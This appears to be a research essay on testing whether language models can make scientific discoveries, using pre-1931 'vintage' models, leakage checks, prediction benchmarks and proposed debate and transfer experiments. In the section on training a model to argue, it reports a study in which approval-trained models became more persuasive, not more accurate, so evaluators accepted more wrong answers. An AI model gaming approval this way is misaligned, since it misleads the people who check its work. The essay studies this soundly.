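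*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that the model mostly failed, even when Hla gave it the thought experiment about the lift. It usually imitated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once replied that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it.

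Even the one good answer is hard to credit fully to the model. Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and he trained another without it. Hindsight in the choice of questions is harder to remove. Hla asked about the photoelectric effect, hot glowing bodies and radioactivity because everyone now knows they mattered, but a physicist in 1900 had to guess which of many unexplained results were worth years of work. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens of text that covers the electron theory of Hendrik Lorentz, one of Einstein's main predecessors, but not special relativity.

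Larger models of the past now exist. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they describe it as the largest such model they know of. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM and compared several of these models on school science questions and historical events. In the table below, the science scores are for base models and the other scores are for versions trained to answer questions. The token count for Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, comes from Willison (2026), *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*.

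| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Tokens | Easy science questions | Earlier events recalled, with year | Later events recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 2.9 billion | 33.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.9% |

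Guessing would score about 25% on the science questions. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than two of these, scored 77.4%. A model that gets nearly half of these easy school science questions wrong is very unlikely to discover relativity.

### Keeping the future out

The last column of the table should be zero. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running journals catalogued under the year of their first issue. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie still had information about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

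A low score in that column doesn't guarantee clean text, because these models don't retain most of their training text. By the same lenient standard, talkie recognised 53.3% of the events from before its cut-off. If it recognises leaked events at that rate too, accounts of about 1.7% of later events got into its training text (0.9/53.3). The real share may be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one. A 1.7% leak would hardly affect a study of Victorian manners, but one encyclopedia entry on relativity could invalidate Hassabis's test.

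Researchers also check a model's cut-off by measuring its surprise at descriptions of events from each decade. Talkie's surprise rises after 1930, as it should. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found that models without a clean cut-off can show the same kind of rise. Surprise at later years rose by the same ratio, 1.09, in one of the paper's models of older text and in a GPT-2 whose training collection included the history used for the test.

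Modern knowledge can also leak in after the text has been cleaned. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during later training, and a 7-billion-parameter version then wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by requiring TypewriterLM's example answers to use only words from an old source passage, plus a few function words. In an Einstein test, a judge trained on texts about relativity would be a much worse problem, because its rewards could steer the model towards the answer without stating it.

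### Whether there is enough old text

GPT-3, the model that Ngo and Yudkowsky were discussing, was trained on 300 billion tokens, only slightly more than talkie, so there is enough old text to train a rough equivalent. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for something like the original ChatGPT. The 2022 Chinchilla constants imply that limited text adds 0.52 nats per token to the loss of a model trained on 22 billion tokens, 0.26 at 260 billion and 0.18 at a trillion, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla itself.

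Those constants come from modern text, and scans of old books make worse training data. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The subject matter of the training text is a bigger problem for physics. Only 70 million of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens come from the Royal Society's scientific papers, although the books in its training data include science too. TypewriterLM and talkie were both trained almost entirely on English text, while Einstein published in German.

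A fair test of a current model isn't feasible. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and nobody can collect that much text from before 1911. A failure by talkie wouldn't separate the views either, because Ngo never expected a model of GPT-3's size to discover relativity. A success would be far more informative, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data.

Levine and colleagues built a useful control, a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of training computation but trained on web text. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, though about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Researchers could also test the twin on problems that scientists solved just after its own text ends. If it failed too, size would explain the old model's failure better than old text would.

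Smaller discoveries would make a better test than relativity. Levine and colleagues point to Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Testing models on hundreds of lesser patents would give a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. Levine and colleagues have also shown models trained only on old text a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Larger models did better, but improvement was slow, and every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. Talkie's best solution changed a plus to a minus, so that a program that shifted letters forward shifted them back instead.

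### Hiding a discovery from a modern model

A much cheaper experiment would be to give a current model a disguised version of a discovery it has read about. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles that avoid the field's terms. The model may still recognize the discovery.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how well a 20-billion-parameter model could judge explanations with and without their real names. The model saw five pairs of explanations, three of them from the history of science, and had to pick the one in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence instead of patching the old theory. With the real names, it was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed everything but still included the information on how well each explanation fitted the data, it was right in 48%, no better than chance.

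Relativity was the exception. The model chose correctly every time, with or without names, because it could recognise (1 − v²)^(−1/2) from the algebra alone. Relativity is the most famous of the discoveries and among the hardest to disguise. Apart from relativity, the result fits Yudkowsky's picture of someone who had read the argument the day before, though it comes from a fairly small model and very few episodes.

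### Predicting results before anyone publishes them

Researchers can test modern models fairly without disguising the questions if the answers didn't exist when the models' training ended. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published BrainBench, which uses summaries of recent neuroscience papers. Each question pairs a real summary with a version that has an altered result. The model's answer is whichever version has the lower perplexity. Models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation, so this ability came from predicting text.

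Yudkowsky's 2023 argument about predicting results sections implies that this should be a harder test than a debate. But follow-up work weakens the case that a high score shows understanding. Luo's group trained a GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience, and it matched the experts. In another study, models trained on scientific text written backwards did about as well as those trained on it forwards. A model as small as that GPT-2 can't hold a conversation about neuroscience, let alone do neuroscience research. It had apparently learned which findings usually go with which methods and brain regions, which is useful knowledge that no neuroscientist has time to collect.

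In a similar test in 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and had GPT-4 predict how various kinds of people would respond. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies unpublished when its training ended, whose results it couldn't have memorized. But a correlation can be high when the order of the effects is right and their sizes are wrong, and GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large. The order might be enough for a government to choose between two messages, but it would need the size to decide whether a policy is worth its cost.

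Choosing between research ideas is closer to what a scientist does. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of ideas for AI research and asked which would work better, using papers published after the models' training. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even when it could look up earlier papers. GPT-4.1, trained on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs and given the same access to earlier papers, reached 77%. On pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

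o3 could discuss these ideas fluently and still had no sense of which would work, which is what Yudkowsky would expect. The trained model is more awkward for him, because he thought that the practice behind a scientist's intuition was too expensive to provide in bulk. Here 6,000 recorded outcomes bought a fair amount of it, at least in a field where experiments are cheap and people publish thousands of them.

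A harder test would ask the model to propose the result instead of choosing between two. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to write chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once, and the variety of the data didn't explain the difference.

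The researchers have a theory of why. If many facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more true facts that the sample missed, much as a birdwatcher who has seen most species only once can expect to see new ones. A model whose probabilities match the data will therefore give some probability to statements it has never seen. Some of these are plausible candidates, and each candidate has a chance between α and β of being true. The ratio of discoveries to false statements among the candidates must then satisfy

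α/(1 − α) ≤ discoveries/falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.25, we can expect the model to produce between one discovery for every nine falsehoods and one for every three. Ignoring small corrections, discoveries can also make up at most β times as large a share of the model's output as the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of training facts appear only once, at most 5% of what the model writes can be discoveries.

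On this account, a text predictor can do more than paraphrase and can discover things, but the same process also produces falsehoods, so somebody has to test the candidates. Pinker would probably accept both claims. Exact matches of this sort also wouldn't trouble Yudkowsky much, because finding another material of a familiar kind falls short of inventing a concept.

To separate the views, a tester should check how well a model predicts results that surprised experts. Suppose most experts predict 140 of 200 results correctly. A model that has only learned the field's habits will do well on those 140 and badly on the other 60. A score of 65% on the 60 would be about 2.3 standard errors above chance (50%). But some results surprise experts because the results themselves are wrong, so somebody would have to repeat those 60 experiments before giving the model credit.

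### A debate that counts new points

Ngo left novelty out of his debate, but language models have since made searching the literature much easier, so it may be worth putting novelty back.

A modest version could use 40 topics in economics. For each topic, a professor writes four objections based on papers or data from after the model's cut-off, and in two of them changes the case so that the usual reply is wrong. Three respondents answer separately in writing, each with an hour and no web access. The first is the model, and the second is an advanced PhD student who has had a day to prepare. The third is a version of Yudkowsky's man with a good memory: the same language model, but restricted to selecting and rewording passages from a library of published economics and required to record the source of every point.

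This makes 120 debates. An editor puts them all into the same style. Three economists from a pool of 12 judges then read each debate, without knowing who wrote what, and mark every point as right or wrong and as relevant or not. At half an hour per reading, each judge would need 15 hours. Nobody searches for earlier sources until the judges have finished, so that novelty can't influence the marks.

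The search for earlier sources is the weak part of the experiment. Suppose the judges accept 400 of the model's points, of which 20 are really new, and the searchers miss the source of one old point in ten. The searchers will report 58 new points, 38 of them old. We can estimate this error from the memory-only speaker, whose points are all old by design. If the judges accept 400 of its points, about 40 will look new. The difference between 58 and 40 is less than two standard errors, too small to be convincing.

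A second search of the points that survived the first would help a lot. If it also found 90% of the remaining sources, about 24 of the model's points and 4 of the other speaker's would be left, a difference of nearly four standard errors. It would probably find fewer, because the remaining sources are the obscure ones. The standard error also assumes that points are independent, and points from the same debate are not. The organisers could estimate the miss rate by planting points from forgotten articles and counting how many the searchers trace.

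Yudkowsky's view predicts that a model could match the student on known points and still make hardly more new ones than the memory-only speaker. On Ngo's view, the model's lead over that speaker in new points should gradually grow as models improve. The students provide a human baseline, because if they made no new points either, a model's score of zero would not be evidence of what it lacks. The organisers should also include a few economists known for original work. If the economists did no better than the students, an hour of debate would evidently be a poor measure of anyone's originality.

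A point can be new and correct but still worthless, such as an objection that applies to only a handful of employers, so the judges could pick the three points on each topic that they would most like to see someone investigate. Better still, some topics could concern policies that take effect within a year, and the speakers could make numerical predictions that the judges could later check. The main difficulty would be the wait rather than the expense. Nobody seems to have run such a debate, although researchers have already tried exams and arguments that cover parts of it.

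### Training a model only to argue

All these experiments measure whether a model has scientific ability, but Yudkowsky's claim was about where that ability comes from. To test that directly, researchers would improve only a model's ability to argue, then check whether its research improved too.

One experiment would train three copies of the same model. The first would be trained by reinforcement learning to defend positions against expert objections, using only known points. The second would get the same amount of training in something unrelated, such as translation, and the third would get random rewards. The third is necessary because random rewards alone have improved Qwen's mathematics scores. All three would then do research tasks that a computer can score, so that a persuasive report couldn't raise the score. Inventing a training method, as in Epoch AI's test, would be a good task.

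Yudkowsky should expect that the copy trained to argue will do no better than the others. If abilities lie on a continuum, it should do somewhat better. If Collins and Evans are right about fluency, it might start level with the others but learn research faster. The experimenters could test this by giving every copy the same small amount of research training and comparing how fast they learn.

Detecting a small effect would take many tasks. If the ordinary copies complete 30% of research tasks, reliably showing that the debater completes 45% takes about 160 tasks for each copy, and showing that it completes 35% takes about 1,400. Training results also vary by chance between runs, so each kind of training would need several runs. An experiment that was too small could easily miss a real difference and seem to confirm Yudkowsky's view.

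It would also be hard to train a model only to argue. A judge who rewards correct replies also teaches the model economics and the habit of checking its work, both of which help with research. Rewarding whatever sounds convincing may not teach either. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and found that the models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. After this training, people who had only a few minutes to check the models' answers accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

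That is the closest thing to a result so far, and it favours Yudkowsky, but the tasks were short and none of them was research. A 2025 result points the other way. Bo Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model to play a very simple form of poker against itself, and its scores in mathematics and general reasoning rose by more than 8%. Training on debate might likewise improve research. Because this was a Qwen model, the random-reward control matters here too. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona trained small models on scientific argument, but tested them only on argument afterwards.

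### What correlations between benchmarks can show

Checking whether existing models that score well on argument also score well on research would be much cheaper. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across dozens of models. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

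Correlations of this kind can't settle the dispute, because newer models have more of everything. Suppose that argument and research each correlate at 0.9 with a model's general level of development. They will then correlate with each other at 0.81 even if neither has any effect on the other. If the observed correlation is 0.85, the part left after allowing for general development is

(0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.21

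With 30 models, a correlation of 0.21 could easily be chance. Developers also choose which abilities to train, so a company that cares about both argument and research will produce models that are good at both. A model that argued very well but could not do research would be more informative than the average trend, because it would show that a model can have one ability without the other. It still wouldn't show that training one never helps the other.

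### Predictions that could fail

Choosing an experiment is easier when each side has said what it expects. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that believers in scaling often haven't done this. The weak scaling hypothesis is just the power law for loss, which would be false if the loss stopped falling. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls, but it doesn't specify which abilities or when. If an ability fails to appear, a believer can always say that the model was too small.

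They add that some sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 70% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 17% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%, so a steady improvement can look like a new ability. They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in a language model. They recommend using several measures and registering predictions before an experiment.

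The complaint is fair to the strong hypothesis as people usually state it, but anyone can fix the problem by adding a number and a date. The complaint also applies to Yudkowsky's concession about shallow learning, until he says how much shallow learning would be enough.

The transfer experiment tests whether one ability brings another, so it doesn't answer the complaint about what scale will bring. Researchers could answer it by training models with one, three and 13 billion parameters on the same text from before 1931 and giving each of them 200 problems that later patents solved. They would record how much help each model needed, because all-or-nothing scoring makes abilities seem to appear suddenly. Before training a much larger model, they would use these results to publish a forecast for it, for example that it will solve 30 of the problems without hints, give or take ten. Someone who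 thinks the design will stall could register a forecast of five. Levine and colleagues already plan to train larger versions of talkie, so the experiment mainly lacks a list of problems and two people willing to register forecasts.
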